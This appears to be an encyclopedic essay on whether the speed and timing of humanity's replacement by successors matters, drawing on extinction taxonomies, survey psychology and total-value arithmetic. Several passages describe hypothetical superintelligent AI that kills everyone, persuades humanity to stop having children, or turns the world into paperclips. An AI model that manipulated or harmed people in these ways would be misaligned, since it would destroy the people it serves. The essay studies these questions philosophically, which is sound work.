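# Does it matter how quickly humanity is replaced?

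## What differs between a slow and a sudden replacement?

In the ethics of human extinction, replacement is a change after which no humans remain and other intelligent beings live in their place. These successors could be a species that evolved from ours, people with engineered genes, or machines. Until the nineteenth century hardly anyone in the West thought that humanity could disappear, and philosophers began to work through the possibilities systematically only around 2015.

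Feelings about replacement seem to depend heavily on how long it takes. Suppose that by 2126 the last human has died and intelligent machines have replaced humanity. Many people would call that a catastrophe, even if nobody was killed. Now suppose that humans go on having children, and over ten million years natural selection turns their descendants into something no biologist would class as human. Few people are troubled by that, though *Homo sapiens* is gone in both cases. Perhaps time itself makes a moral difference, or perhaps something that usually comes with it does. One of the two reactions may also be a mistake.

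Here, "human" means a member of *Homo sapiens*. Some writers use the word more widely. *‘Humanity’*, a paper on the word's several senses, defines the scientific sense as any member of the genus *Homo*. Some philosophers also include any descendants of comparable moral status, so "humanity" in their sense would survive some replacements.

### Kinds of extinction

The philosopher Émile Torres (2023), in *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, counts at least six kinds of extinction that humanity could undergo. Three of them matter for replacement:

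- Terminal extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and stays gone, whatever comes afterwards.
- Final extinction happens if *Homo sapiens* dies out and leaves no successors.
- Normative extinction happens if humanity has successors but they lack something that successors ought to have, such as consciousness.

A replacement is therefore a terminal extinction that is not final. Whether it is also normative depends on what the successors are like and what the person judging thinks they should be like. In one of Torres's examples, a species of genetically modified "posthumans" arises over one or two generations, after which the remaining humans die out. In another, computer scientists build a population of intelligent machines and humanity dwindles until nobody is left. Torres also considers an artificial intelligence that kills everyone and then makes paperclips forever. Torres counts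 anything that comes after us as a successor, so this AI would be one, but most people would judge the extinction normative as well as terminal.

Torres uses these definitions to argue that some technologists who warn of "human extinction" fear only the final and normative kinds and would welcome the terminal kind. The definitions are useful whether or not that accusation is fair, but they don't distinguish by speed. A replacement that takes a century falls under the same heading as one that takes ten million years. Timing does appear elsewhere in Torres's scheme. The notes to the FUTURES Podcast's *Human Extinction w/ Dr. Émile P. Torres & Prof. Steve Fuller* list "premature extinction" as a separate topic, after the three kinds above.

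### Pseudoextinction and the lifespan of species

A species can disappear slowly by evolving into another with no break in descent, which biologists call pseudoextinction. The zoologist Robert May (2012), in *Q&A*, gives the example of the horse. A series of species with different names forms a single continuum from *Eohippus*, an early ancestor, to the modern horse. *Eohippus* no longer exists, but its line of descent continues in horses today. Presumably no mare along the way gave birth to a foal of another species, and palaeontologists drew the boundaries between species where it was convenient.

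To tell whether a species turned into another or died out, palaeontologists look at whether the two species lived at the same time. *A new, transitional centrosaurine ceratopsid from the Upper Cretaceous Two Medicine Formation*, a study of horned dinosaurs from Montana, explains the reasoning. If closely related forms follow one another in the rock without overlapping, and their anatomy is intermediate, the evidence fits one species turning into the next. If someone later finds both forms in the same period, that hypothesis fails and the line must have split.

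May reproduces estimates by the palaeontologist David Raup that the average mammal species lasts about one million years, or one to two million for mammals of the Cenozoic, the era since the dinosaurs. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, collect extinction rates instead. Estimates from fossils range from 0.4 extinctions per million species-years for Cenozoic mammals to as many as 1.8 for mammals generally, which correspond to average lifespans of 2.5 million years and roughly 560,000 years. (Molecular family trees give much lower rates, though critics dispute the method.) For hominins, the group that includes humans and their extinct relatives, the median species spans about 620,000 years of the fossil record, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in it. *Homo sapiens* is at least 200,000 years old.

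By these figures, ten million years is a very long time for a species to last. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues assume a constant risk of extinction, so the probability that a species survives for a time *t* is *e*<sup>−*μt*</sup>, where *μ* is the yearly extinction rate. If the average lifespan is one million years, the chance of lasting ten million more is *e*<sup>−10</sup>, or about 1 in 22,000. If the average is 2.5 million years, the chance is about 1 in 55. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that humans may do better than a typical mammal, since they are numerous, widespread and eat almost anything. Humans may also do worse, because the calculation leaves out nuclear war and all other human-made dangers. Still, someone who is untroubled by the absence of humans in ten million years is accepting an outcome that we would expect from the record of other mammals. That record also does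 not always show whether a species died out or changed so much that its descendants were given a new name.

### Date, duration and what comes with speed

"Quickly" can refer to how soon a replacement begins (its date), how long it takes from the first change to the last human (its duration), or how long humans and their successors are alive together (the overlap). The overlap need not match the duration. A species that turns into another by imperceptible steps may take a million years to do so without clear members of the two ever being alive together, but a separate line of machines could live beside humans throughout a long human decline. Torres mentions that posthumans might keep "legacy humans" in pens, as we keep sheep, or in their homes, as we keep dogs, and such an arrangement has no inherent time limit.

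When people picture a fast replacement, they also tend to picture killing and force, and often a break in descent, with successors who are nobody's children. They imagine enormous differences between neighbouring generations too. A comparison between a fast case and a slow one therefore usually changes several of these factors along with speed.

*If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) describes two ways a superintelligent machine could end humanity. In one, it kills everyone on Earth over a week. In the other, it persuades everyone that having children is wrong, and humanity dies out over 120 years. Nearly anyone would prefer the second, but that preference is poor evidence that duration matters, because only the first involves killing eight billion people. The philosopher David Benatar, who believes it would be better if humanity ended, calls these two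 kinds of extinction "killing-extinction" and "dying-extinction", and accepts only the latter. Torres adds a case in which the machine kills everyone instantly, without pain or warning. This is faster than the week of killing but causes no suffering, so even among killing-extinctions, a faster one is not always crueller.

Killing can accompany slow change too. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that our own lineage probably drove some other hominin species to extinction, a process that could easily outlast anyone who took part in it. Speed doesn't determine whether a change is forced, since a government could ration human births for a thousand years against the wishes of everyone affected, while a population might freely choose a rapid change. Nor does it determine whether the replacements descend from us. Torres's genetically modified posthumans could appear within two generations and still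 have human parents, while the machines in Torres's other example break the line of descent however long humanity takes to dwindle.

The difference between neighbouring generations is harder to separate from the speed of replacement. If a generation lasts 25 years, a century holds four generations and ten million years hold 400,000. If both routes lead from the same humans to the same successors, the average change per generation is therefore 100,000 times larger on the fast route. The change could be uneven, with long stable periods and a few leaps, but the average would be the same. Someone who objects to sudden replacement because children would differ too much from their parents is therefore objecting to its speed, unlike someone who objects to killing.

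### The four cases

The four cases below use round numbers to compare replacements that differ in speed but are alike in other respects. In all four, the successors are the same kind of being and live equally well, and nobody kills anyone. In the sudden cases, every human lives out a natural life while the new generation consists of successors. In the slow cases, the change comes in steps too small for any generation to notice.

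| Case | Replacement begins | It takes | The last human dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and soon | now | about a century | in about a century |
| Sudden and remote | in ten million years | about a century | in ten million years |
| Slow and starting now | now | ten million years | in ten million years |
| Slow and starting in the remote future | in ten million years | ten million years | in twenty million years |

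The dates in the last column are exact only for the sudden cases, because in a slow case the last human is as hard to identify as the last *Eohippus*.

Comparing a sudden replacement soon with a sudden replacement in the remote future varies the date but not the duration. Duration is harder to isolate, because changing it also changes when the replacement starts or ends. Someone who prefers a slow replacement starting now to a sudden one soon may like gentle change, or may only want humans to be around for longer. Comparing the slow replacement with the sudden, remote one helps to tell which. Both end at the same time, but in the sudden case humans just like us exist until the final century, while in the slow case our successors drift away from us throughout. Someone who wants as much human history as possible should therefore choose the sudden, remote replacement, while someone who minds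 abruptness should choose the slow one.

The cases are artificial. Ten million years of natural selection would be unlikely to produce the same beings as a laboratory this century, and readers may still imagine violence in a sudden replacement after agreeing to leave it out. But a replacement without killing is less far-fetched than it looks. Torres observes that a species can disappear even if some of its members keep having children, as long as births stay below the replacement level. Estimates of the smallest population that can sustain itself run from 150 to 40,000 people. If each generation were three-quarters the size of the one before, with thirty years between generations, eight billion people would fall to those levels in roughly 1,300 to 1,900 years, which is neither sudden nor slow on the table's scale. Real replacements might well fall in between too, but the four cases use the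 extremes because any effect of time should be easiest to see there.

Consent and descent can each be present or absent in any of the four cases, as long as the cases being compared match in both respects. The four cases can then test the arguments that follow, since anyone who thinks the timescale matters should be able to say which case is worse and why.

### Bad, wrong, and fitting to mind

Calling one kind of replacement "worse" than another can mean that it is a worse outcome, that it would be more wrong to bring about, or that it makes sense to feel more grief or dread about it.

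In discussing the badness of extinction, Torres separates Going Extinct, the process with any suffering and early death it involves, from Being Extinct, the condition afterwards. Replacement changes Being Extinct, since successors inhabit the world afterwards. All four cases involve the same sort of successors and no killing, so a difference in badness would have to come from the timing itself, from other harms of the transition, or from lives that are possible on one schedule but not another.

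An event can be wrong only if some agent is responsible for it. Nobody is responsible if natural selection turns our descendants into another species, but a replacement this century would almost certainly be somebody's project. Part of the unease about the near case may therefore be about the people responsible and have little to do with when it happens. A fair comparison would make people responsible for both replacements, for instance by imagining that the slow one results from a programme of tiny genetic changes that its founders intend to run for ten million years.

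Moral theories also disagree about what makes ending humanity wrong. Torres cites the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who saw no crime in one person's celibacy but called a universal refusal to have children "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Torres also cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who applies contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. She concludes that extinction is not wrong if it has no involuntary bad effects on the people alive at the time. Both were writing about extinction in general. If happy successors took humanity's place, Sidgwick's objection would presumably weaken, while a contractualist would still consider what happens to the last humans.

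It can be fitting to mind one outcome more than another that is equally bad. A stranger's death may be as bad as your sister's, but it makes sense to grieve more for your sister. Lenman (2002), in *On becoming extinct*, takes this kind of position about humanity. He thinks it does not matter, from an impersonal point of view, when we disappear, but he finds it reasonable for particular people to want successors who will remember them and their work. The philosopher Toby Handfield, in *A good exit*, similarly traces the main reasons for prolonging the species to the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If they are right, it can be reasonable to grieve more over a sudden replacement that comes soon than over an equally sudden one in the distant future, even if the two are known to be equally bad.

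## What do people judge about near and remote replacements?

No published study appears to have measured whether people mind a replacement this century more than one that takes ten million years. The closest research covers extinction without successors and people's concern for future generations.

### Judgments about extinction

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 183 Americans whether human extinction would be bad, and 78% said it would. To find out why, they adapted a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit. New participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. Most people ranked them in that order. The researchers then asked those people whether the difference in badness was greater between no catastrophe and 80% dying,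 or between 80% and 100% dying.

Someone who thinks mainly about the victims should say that going from no deaths to 80% of people dying is a bigger step than going from 80% to 100%. Someone more concerned with humanity's future should say the second step is bigger, because the surviving 20% could rebuild. Schubert and colleagues describe people who choose the second step as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

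Some participants saw one of four other versions of the question. In the first, the victims were zebras. In the second, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. The third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences. In the fourth, participants read that if humanity survived, it would enjoy a very long future without war, crime or sadness. The participants were 1,251 members of the British public, 855 Americans, 196 Oxford students and 71 people who considered reducing existential risk the most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order.

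| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23.5% | 18.8% | 36.9% | 85.7% |
| Zebras | 44.3% | 34.6% | – | – |
| Sterility | 46.6% | 28.8% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50.3% | 39.5% | – | – |
| Very good future | 76.7% | 66.9% | 76.8% | 94.6% |

The sterility version is the most relevant to replacement, because nobody dies early and humanity disappears in about a century. In Britain it doubled the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad. The American increase was smaller and not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.059). Schubert and colleagues conclude that when a catastrophe kills people, participants focus on the deaths and think less about the loss of the future.

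But all of these human catastrophes happen all at once, and none leaves successors. In Torres's terms, the ones that kill everyone are final extinctions. So we can't tell whether participants minded that no humans would be left or that nobody of any kind would be left. The version with the very good future has a similar problem, because it also told participants that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture, which successors might preserve.

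Newer surveys in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) found much the same attitude to extinction in general. Between 66% and 70% of people in two American samples and one Chinese sample thought that extinction within a hundred years would be bad, and 21% to 27% thought it would be neither good nor bad. Participants were about equally divided between assuming a sudden process and assuming a gradual one, though most had pictured a catastrophe that killed everyone and caused great suffering. Coleman and colleagues also asked 251 Americans to compare immediate with gradual extinction, and painful with painless. They report in the article that people thought painful extinction was worse, but give the answers about speed only in a supplement. In any case, the question was about extinction without successors.

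*Preferences for the long-term continuation of humanity*, a poster by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, comes closest to testing whether the date of replacement matters. Participants compared a future with one million people at a time for 300,000 years to one with a billion people at a time for 300 years. They preferred the longer future, though both had the same total number of people and the same level of happiness. The abstract gives no percentages, so the preference could be strong or slight. If it holds up, people want humanity to last for its own sake, in addition to wanting many happy lives. That would count against an early replacement, unless people only want intelligent life of some kind to last.

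### Opinion surveys on AI

Apart from informal polls by the economist Robin Hanson, no survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether people would accept replacement by AI or by enhanced descendants. Pollsters have asked about the pace of AI, and YouGov (2026) found that 65% of Americans think it is advancing too quickly and 1% too slowly. But people might say AI is advancing too quickly because they worry about jobs, without having thought about replacement.

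YouGov also asked whether everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds an artificial superintelligence, and 22% of Americans agreed while 50% disagreed. The answers are predictions about whether people will be killed, so we learn little from them about what people value. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed debates about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast and found that guests disagreed about existential risk mainly because they had different forecasts and beliefs about cause and effect. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who were on opposite sides, both treated human extinction as unacceptable.

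The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults, most of whom opposed developing human-level AI until someone can prove it safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for such restrictions. The finding doesn't show what the same people would think if the AI were safe and humanity then gradually dwindled.

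The survey question closest to replacement comes from the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026). In that survey, 64.4% of Americans agreed at least somewhat that using AI in science and technology will "make it too difficult to say what is human and what is not", and 65.9% agreed that it will let humanity push beyond its current limits. If everyone answered both questions, at least 30% expect AI both to blur the boundary of what is human and to expand human abilities, but the answers don't show whether they would welcome that combination.

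### Psychological distance

Psychologists use the term "psychological distance" for how remote something feels in time, in space or socially. People tend to imagine distant events in less detail, which weakens their emotional response.

*Intertemporal Empathy Decline*, by Coleman and DeSteno, reports an experiment in which 2,448 people were asked to imagine someone with a respiratory illness, either today or in 200 years. Empathy averaged 6.03 on a nine-point scale for the present sufferer and 5.33 for the future one. Participants could also give up to $20 to a charity that reduces air pollution. They gave an average of $10.50 if they read that it would help people alive now, and $9.89 if they read that it would help people in 200 years.

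The participants don't seem to have thought that people in the future suffer less. In another of Coleman and DeSteno's experiments, people read about a woman named Mary who broke her ankle, either that year or 25 years later. They felt less distress about the later injury, but their estimates of her pain did not differ significantly. In a further experiment, the researchers asked some people to spend thirty seconds imagining a sick Mary 200 years from now, including her expression and the sounds she made. These people felt about as much empathy as those who read about a sick Mary in the present. However, nobody was asked to imagine the present Mary in the same way, so vivid imagination might increase empathy at any date.

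These results are hard to apply directly to replacement, because a replacement without killing need not involve anyone in pain, and ten million years is 50,000 times longer than 200. If they do apply, they would help explain why a remote replacement troubles people less than a near one. They might also help explain why people accept that humanity will end eventually but would be dismayed if it ended soon, a puzzle raised by the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. They would not explain a preference for gradual change. A sudden replacement in ten million years is at least as distant as a slow one that begins now, so on this account it should be no more upsetting.

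### Insensitivity to large numbers

People may also react more weakly because their feelings and judgments often don't grow in proportion to the quantities involved. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues asked how likely extinction this century would have to be before preventing it should become society's highest priority. The median answer was 20%. Among participants who had first answered the same question about a risk to everyone in a city of one million, the median for extinction was only 9.5%.

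Extinction would kill the same number of people whichever question came first, so participants most likely didn't fully appreciate its size until they had a smaller disaster to compare it with. Even 9.5% is very high for someone who cares only about expected deaths. If they required a 10% risk for a city of one million, they should require a risk of only 1 in 80,000 for a world of eight billion. The comparison lowered the threshold, but it had no significant effect on how highly participants ranked preventing extinction against issues such as healthcare and education.

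That experiment varied what people compared extinction with, but not how long humanity would last. The best evidence on time comes from *Mapping prescriptive beliefs on seventh generation stewardship* (Law, Syropoulos and colleagues, 2025), which asked Americans to rate their moral concern for each of the next fifty 25-year generations from 0 to 3. About a fifth of people in these studies care about distant generations nearly as much as near ones. For everyone else, average concern fell below 1, which marks the outermost fringe of the moral circle, at the eighth generation, or about 200 years. In two other studies covering a hundred generations, concern was close to zero after about fifty, or 1,250 years.

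### A thousand years and ten million

For most people, then, a thousand years is near the limit of moral concern. Concern had almost disappeared at 1,250 years, so it can fall very little further between then and ten million years, which is 8,000 times as far away.

People can tell a thousand years from ten million as numbers. The participants who chose between humanity lasting 300 years and 300,000 also responded to a thousandfold difference when they saw both figures together. But probably no one can imagine ten million years as distinct from a thousand. Coleman and DeSteno cite research showing that people become less sensitive to additional distance as things get further away. If one group judged a replacement that took a thousand years and another judged one that took ten million, their answers might well be similar.

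If people react the same way to humanity being replaced over a thousand years as over ten million, that would count against the idea that they are calm about slow replacement because it is gradual. For the same overall change, the average difference between parents and children would be 10,000 times as large over a thousand years. Someone who reacts the same way to both is probably responding to a vague impression of a very long time.

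### Explaining and discrediting a reaction

Even if psychologists could fully explain why remote replacements trouble people less, the reaction might still be justified. Psychology can presumably also explain why people grieve more for a sister than for a stranger, and few would conclude that this is a mistake. An explanation discredits a reaction when it shows that people would react that way whether or not they had a good reason to.

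Law, Young and Syropoulos (2025) list four causes of weaker concern for future people: limited imagination, a lack of affinity with people distant in time, uncertainty about the future, and reluctance to put future well-being ahead of present needs. Uncertainty can be a good reason to worry less, since a replacement predicted for ten million years from now may never happen. This does not apply to the four cases, where the replacement is certain. Difficulty in imagining a loss does not affect how great the loss is. Lack of affinity is more contentious. Lenman could accept it as a reason to grieve less, but someone judging outcomes impartially would ignore it.

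Psychological explanations can also undermine the stronger reaction to near replacement. If people dread a replacement this century because they picture a massacre, as most participants did when Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction, their dread is poor evidence against a peaceful one. The same may apply if they are showing status quo bias, an unreasoned preference for the way things are. Readers could check their own reaction by imitating Coleman and DeSteno's exercise and picturing the last human in ten million years, old and well cared for, among successors who don't quite get her jokes. If that seems as sad as the same scene in 2126, distance probably explains much of their calm about remote replacement.

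### An experiment to isolate duration

In an experiment, researchers could randomly assign each participant to read one of the four cases. The successors, their quality of life and the people responsible would be the same in every case. Participants would rate how bad the outcome was, how wrong it would be to bring it about and how sad it made them. They would also say whether they had imagined killing or force, since they may do so even if told not to.

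To isolate the effect of duration, the researchers would need to compare the sudden, remote replacement with both slow ones, since it starts when one of them starts and ends when the other ends. The table shows which case people should prefer, depending on what they care about.

| What people care about | Same start | Same end |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual change | Slow | Slow |
| More time with humans like us | Slow | Sudden |
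| Keeping change far away | Little difference | Sudden |

Only a preference for the slow replacement over both sudden ones would be good evidence that people value gradual change. Comparing the two sudden replacements would show how the date affects people's judgments.

The effects could be small. Coleman and DeSteno found differences in empathy of about 0.2 to 0.35 standard deviations, and an experiment needs roughly 400 people per case to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2. Another group could read about a replacement lasting a thousand years, to test whether duration matters. It would also help to identify people whose concern for future generations hardly declines with distance. If others are calm about remote replacement because it is distant, these people should be noticeably less calm.

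After giving their ratings, participants could read all four cases side by side and change their answers. Some might decide their first reaction was a mistake, while others might still prefer a slow replacement and be able to explain why.

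## Does the total value of the future depend on when or how fast humanity is replaced?

We can compare the four cases by their total well-being rather than by how people feel about them. On the total view, one outcome is better than another if it contains more well-being overall, no matter who has that well-being or when they live. Da Silva (2015) argues in *Offsetting the Harms of Extinction* that human extinction is bad only because it may cause suffering and because it prevents the well-being that people would otherwise have had. If he is right, successors who live well make up for some or all of the loss.

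### The calculation

Suppose humanity produces value *h* each year, which depends on how many people there are and how well they live. Its successors would produce *s* each year. Civilisation ends *E* years from now, whether or not humanity is replaced. The replacement starts in *T* years and takes *D* years, with successors taking over at an even pace.

Without a replacement, the total is *hE*. With one, humans produce *hT* before the change and successors produce *s*(*E* − *T* − *D*) after it. During the change, the yearly value moves evenly from *h* to *s*, so it averages (*h* + *s*)/2 and adds up to *D*(*h* + *s*)/2. Subtracting these three amounts from *hE* gives

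loss = (*h* − *s*)(*E* − *T* − *D*/2)

Let *h* be 1, so that one unit is the value humanity produces in a year, and let *s* be 0.8. If the replacement starts in 100 years and civilisation lasts a billion years, an instant change loses just under 200 million units. Spreading the change over a million years reduces that loss by 100,000 units, or 0.05%. If civilisation lasts only two million years, an instant change loses about 400,000 units, and spreading it over a million years reduces the loss by the same 100,000 units, or 25%.

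A slower replacement loses less value only because humans are around for longer. A change that runs evenly from year 100 to year 1,000,100 loses exactly as much value as an instant one at the midpoint, in year 500,100. The table gives the midpoint and the loss for each of the four cases, again with *s* at 0.8.

| Case | Midpoint | Loss if civilisation lasts 20 million years | Loss if it lasts a billion years |
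|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden and soon | 50 years | 4 million | 200 million |
| Slow and starting now | 5 million years | 3 million | 199 million |
| Sudden and remote | 10 million years | 2 million | 198 million |
| Slow and starting in the remote future | 15 million years | 1 million | 197 million |

On the total view, a sudden replacement in ten million years is better than a gradual one that finishes at the same time, because it keeps humans in full numbers for longer. The total view therefore doesn't support valuing gradual change for its own sake. If civilisation lasts a billion years, it also gives little support to the claim that a replacement this century would be far worse than the same replacement in ten million years, since the two losses differ by only 1%. If successors produce as much value as humans, the loss is zero at every date and speed.

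Successors could produce as much total value as humans even if each of them lived less well. Eight billion people with a well-being of 1 each produce less value than eighty billion successors with a well-being of 0.12 each, so on the total view this replacement would be an improvement. Many philosophers regard such results as a reason to doubt the view. The extreme version, which Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, is that for any population with excellent lives, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. If we ranked outcomes by average well-being instead, the replacement in the example would be a loss. But when populations are equal in size, the average and the total rank the four cases the same way.

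Da Silva points out that benefits to people already alive can offset the loss of future well-being. He is thinking of cases where the last generation can have extraordinarily good lives only if humanity goes extinct early. If civilisation could otherwise last a long time, those benefits would have to be enormous. Humanity produces 100 units a century at its present rate, so a replacement would have to make this century about two million times as good to make up for a loss of 200 million units.

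### Do people who never exist count as a loss?

In *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?*, Roberts (2025) rejects a premise behind the sum. She gives the example of a happy third child she could have had without making anybody worse off, and thinks the world is no worse for the child's absence. In her view, a person's loss counts against an outcome only if that person exists in it at some point. In the four cases, the humans whose places the successors take never exist, so their missing happiness would not count against the replacement.

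The philosopher Jeff McMahan thinks such losses do count. He argues that if a child's misery would be a reason not to have the child, a child's happiness should be a reason to have it. Roberts replies that a miserable child exists in the outcome where it suffers, but a happy child whose parents decide against having it does not exist in the outcome where it misses out.

If Roberts is right, happening early or quickly doesn't make a replacement that harms nobody any worse. Bringing happier beings into existence doesn't make it any better either, which matters for the argument that humanity ought to step aside.

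### When successors live better lives

If *s* is greater than *h*, the loss in the formula is negative. Replacement is then a gain, and every year of delay has a cost. The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, argues that in these circumstances humanity should engineer its own extinction. He relies on four premises:

1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for happiness.
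2. It will be fairly easy to create them without human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. We should make later generations much better off whenever we can do so fairly cheaply, even if different people will then exist.
4. Resources are finite, and artificial beings could use them to produce more well-being than humans can.

Shiller does not want anyone to use force or commit suicide. People could have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation could be much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether we are obliged to replace ourselves, and calls it only "the good and decent thing" for our species to do.

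The third premise is the argument's main moral claim. Shiller defends it by comparing it with a more widely accepted principle: we should not benefit ourselves if future generations would lose far more as a result. Most people think it would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even though different people will be born if we stop. In that case no particular person is worse off because of our choice, so the wrong seems to lie in choosing a lower level of well-being over a higher one. Shiller sees no good reason to condemn that choice when we cause a decline but excuse it when we pass up an improvement. Roberts could disagree, since on her view a happy human future is not worse merely because happier beings could have existed instead. This doesn't commit her to the view Shiller considers extreme, that we owe little to future generations, because she thinks we owe a great deal to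 whoever will exist, though nothing to people who never will.

Shiller acknowledges that sceptics may reasonably doubt whether we could ever know that an artificial mind was conscious. Even a modest doubt can reverse his conclusion. Suppose humans produce 1 unit of value a year, conscious successors would produce 1.2, and unconscious successors would produce none. If the chance of creating unconscious successors is above one in six, replacement has a lower expected value than keeping humans.

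He also considers improving humans instead of replacing them, but thinks that repairing bodies and minds that evolution shaped for survival would probably be harder than designing new ones, and that even perfected humans would need a lot of food and land. He answers the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial beings could be more varied than we are, and that we could keep a small number of humans anyway.

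That last concession weakens the case for ending humanity altogether. Estimates of the smallest self-sustaining population go up to 40,000 people, or one for every 200,000 people alive today. If they used resources in proportion to their numbers, giving those resources to artificial beings would add almost nothing to the total. So even if all four of Shiller's premises are true, they mainly support having far fewer humans. Even a slight reason to keep the remaining 40,000, such as their own wishes, would outweigh the gain from their extinction.

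There is also little reason to hurry. Suppose that *s* is 1.2 and civilisation lasts a billion years. Delaying the replacement by a century would reduce the gain of about 200 million units by 20. People could make up this loss by using the time to design successors who produced an extra 0.00000002 units a year. If humanity instead dwindled over 1,900 years while successors took its place at an even pace, the total would be 190 units lower than with an instant replacement. Shiller asks only for comparatively small sacrifices, and going slowly would make the sacrifice smaller for anyone who found the change distressing.

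### Impartial sums and delaying AI

Utilitarians disagree about whether the same arithmetic supports delaying advanced AI. The usual argument for delay is that an existential catastrophe would destroy nearly all future value, while a delay would only postpone the benefits of AI. One objection is that machines that displaced humanity, unlike an asteroid, could build a civilisation of their own. Unless we have reason to expect them to produce less value than humans, we have no reason to think that the total value of the future would fall.

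A delay could also lead to more deaths if AI would improve medicine. Roughly 60 million people die each year. In the extreme case where AI could prevent all of these deaths, a ten-year pause would lead to 600 million more deaths. If the same pause lowered the chance of AI killing all eight billion of us from 2% to 1%, it would save an expected 80 million lives.

Someone who gives no special weight to the human species should take this objection seriously. But being unsure whether successors would do better or worse than humans is different from knowing that they would do equally well. Suppose humanity produces 1 unit of value a year, and successors are equally likely to produce 0 or 2. Replacing humanity immediately then has the same expected value as never replacing it, 1 unit a year. If a century of research could show how much successors would produce, people could replace humanity only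 if the answer was 2 units, and otherwise keep humanity's 1. The expected value after that century would be 1.5 units a year, and over a billion years the gain would far exceed any value lost by waiting.

This reply works only if research can answer the question and if people could still stop the replacement afterwards. It would not help someone who wants humans to continue even if successors turn out to be better. That person needs to claim that humanity has a value of its own, which the total value of the future leaves out.

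### If humanity would have died out anyway

The formula compares a replacement with a future in which humans last as long as their successors would. If humanity would in fact die out in *X* years and successors would last until *E*, the loss becomes

loss = *h*(*X* − *T* − *D*/2) − *s*(*E* − *T* − *D*/2)

Suppose humans would last another million years and *s* is 0.8. If humanity were replaced instantly now, its successors would have to last 1.25 million years to make up for their lower yearly value, and any years beyond that would be a gain.

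Alternatively, successors might face the same dangers as humans and die out whenever humans would have. If the chance of extinction is one in a million each year, as it would be for a typical mammal, an instant replacement today has an expected loss of 200,000 units. For a replacement in ten million years, the expected loss is only 9 units, because the chance that anyone will still be around then is only about 1 in 22,000. This is an impartial reason to worry less about a remote replacement. The four cases exclude this reason by assuming that humanity is certain to survive, but people may find that assumption hard to keep in mind when they think about ten million years.

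Less is also lost by replacing humanity if it is about to die out anyway. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, would prefer to save humanity but propose artificial successors as a last resort. If climate change or an incurable virus made extinction unavoidable, they would have humanoid robots take over, each perhaps trained to reproduce a particular person's memories, habits and tastes. The robots might not be conscious and so might preserve only part of the value of human life, but Lavazza and Vilaça think this is better than losing all of it. The robots might even restart biological life. The plan suits slow disasters, since a nuclear war would leave no time to build many robots unless people had prepared them in advance.

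In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, Erler objects that Lavazza and Vilaça are too quick to accept extinction and that the effort would be better spent on preventing it. He grants that it might be irresponsible to have no fallback at all. Suppose, for example, there is a 10% chance of extinction and robots would produce a fifth as much value as humans. Having the robots ready is then worth 2% of the value of humanity's future. Spending the same money on prevention is better if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than two percentage points.

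Erler also doubts that unconscious robots would be worth even a fifth as much as humans. He thinks few of us would want to live extra years as a sleepwalker, even if we wrote a great novel in that state, and fewer still if nobody would ever consciously read it. If a world of unconscious robots has no value, having them ready as a fallback is worth nothing, however likely extinction is. Erler acknowledges that the argument for a fallback is much stronger if the successors would be conscious.

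### Discounting the future

So far, a unit of value has counted the same no matter when it occurs. Economists usually give future benefits less weight the later they come. At a discount rate of 0.1% a year, a loss in 1,000 years keeps 37% of its weight, and a loss in a million years keeps about 10<sup>−434</sup> of it.

Discounting makes duration much more important. If *ρ* is the yearly rate and the future is very long, the discounted loss from a replacement that starts now is

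loss = (*h* − *s*)(1 − *e*<sup>−*ρD*</sup>)/(*ρ*<sup>2</sup>*D*)

With *s* at 0.8 and a discount rate of 0.1%, an almost instant replacement loses about 200 units of value, while one that takes a million years loses 0.2. Slowing the change down removes 99.9% of the loss, compared with 0.05% when every year of a billion-year civilisation counts equally. A sudden replacement in ten million years loses practically nothing. These results match many people's reactions to replacement, so it matters whether discounting is justified.

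Mogensen, in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, explains the formula that economists use, which comes from the philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *r* is the discount rate. The term *ηg* reflects the expectation that people will be richer in future and so benefit less from extra wealth. Since *h* and *s* measure well-being rather than wealth, only *δ* is relevant to the sums above. Economists include different things in *δ*. William Nordhaus set it at 1.5% a year because he accepts pure time preference, which gives a good less weight just because it comes later. Nicholas Stern rejects pure time preference and set *δ* at 0.1%, as an estimate of the yearly chance that humanity goes extinct.

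A discount for extinction risk accounts for the chance that nobody will be around to benefit. It doesn't apply if we stipulate that humanity survives, and using it after already multiplying by the chance of survival would count the same risk twice. A constant risk of 0.1% a year for a million years is also implausible. Suppose there is just a 1% chance that the true risk is one in a million a year. Humanity's chance of surviving a million years is then more than 0.3%, compared with about 10<sup>−434</sup> if the risk were certain to stay at 0.1% a year.

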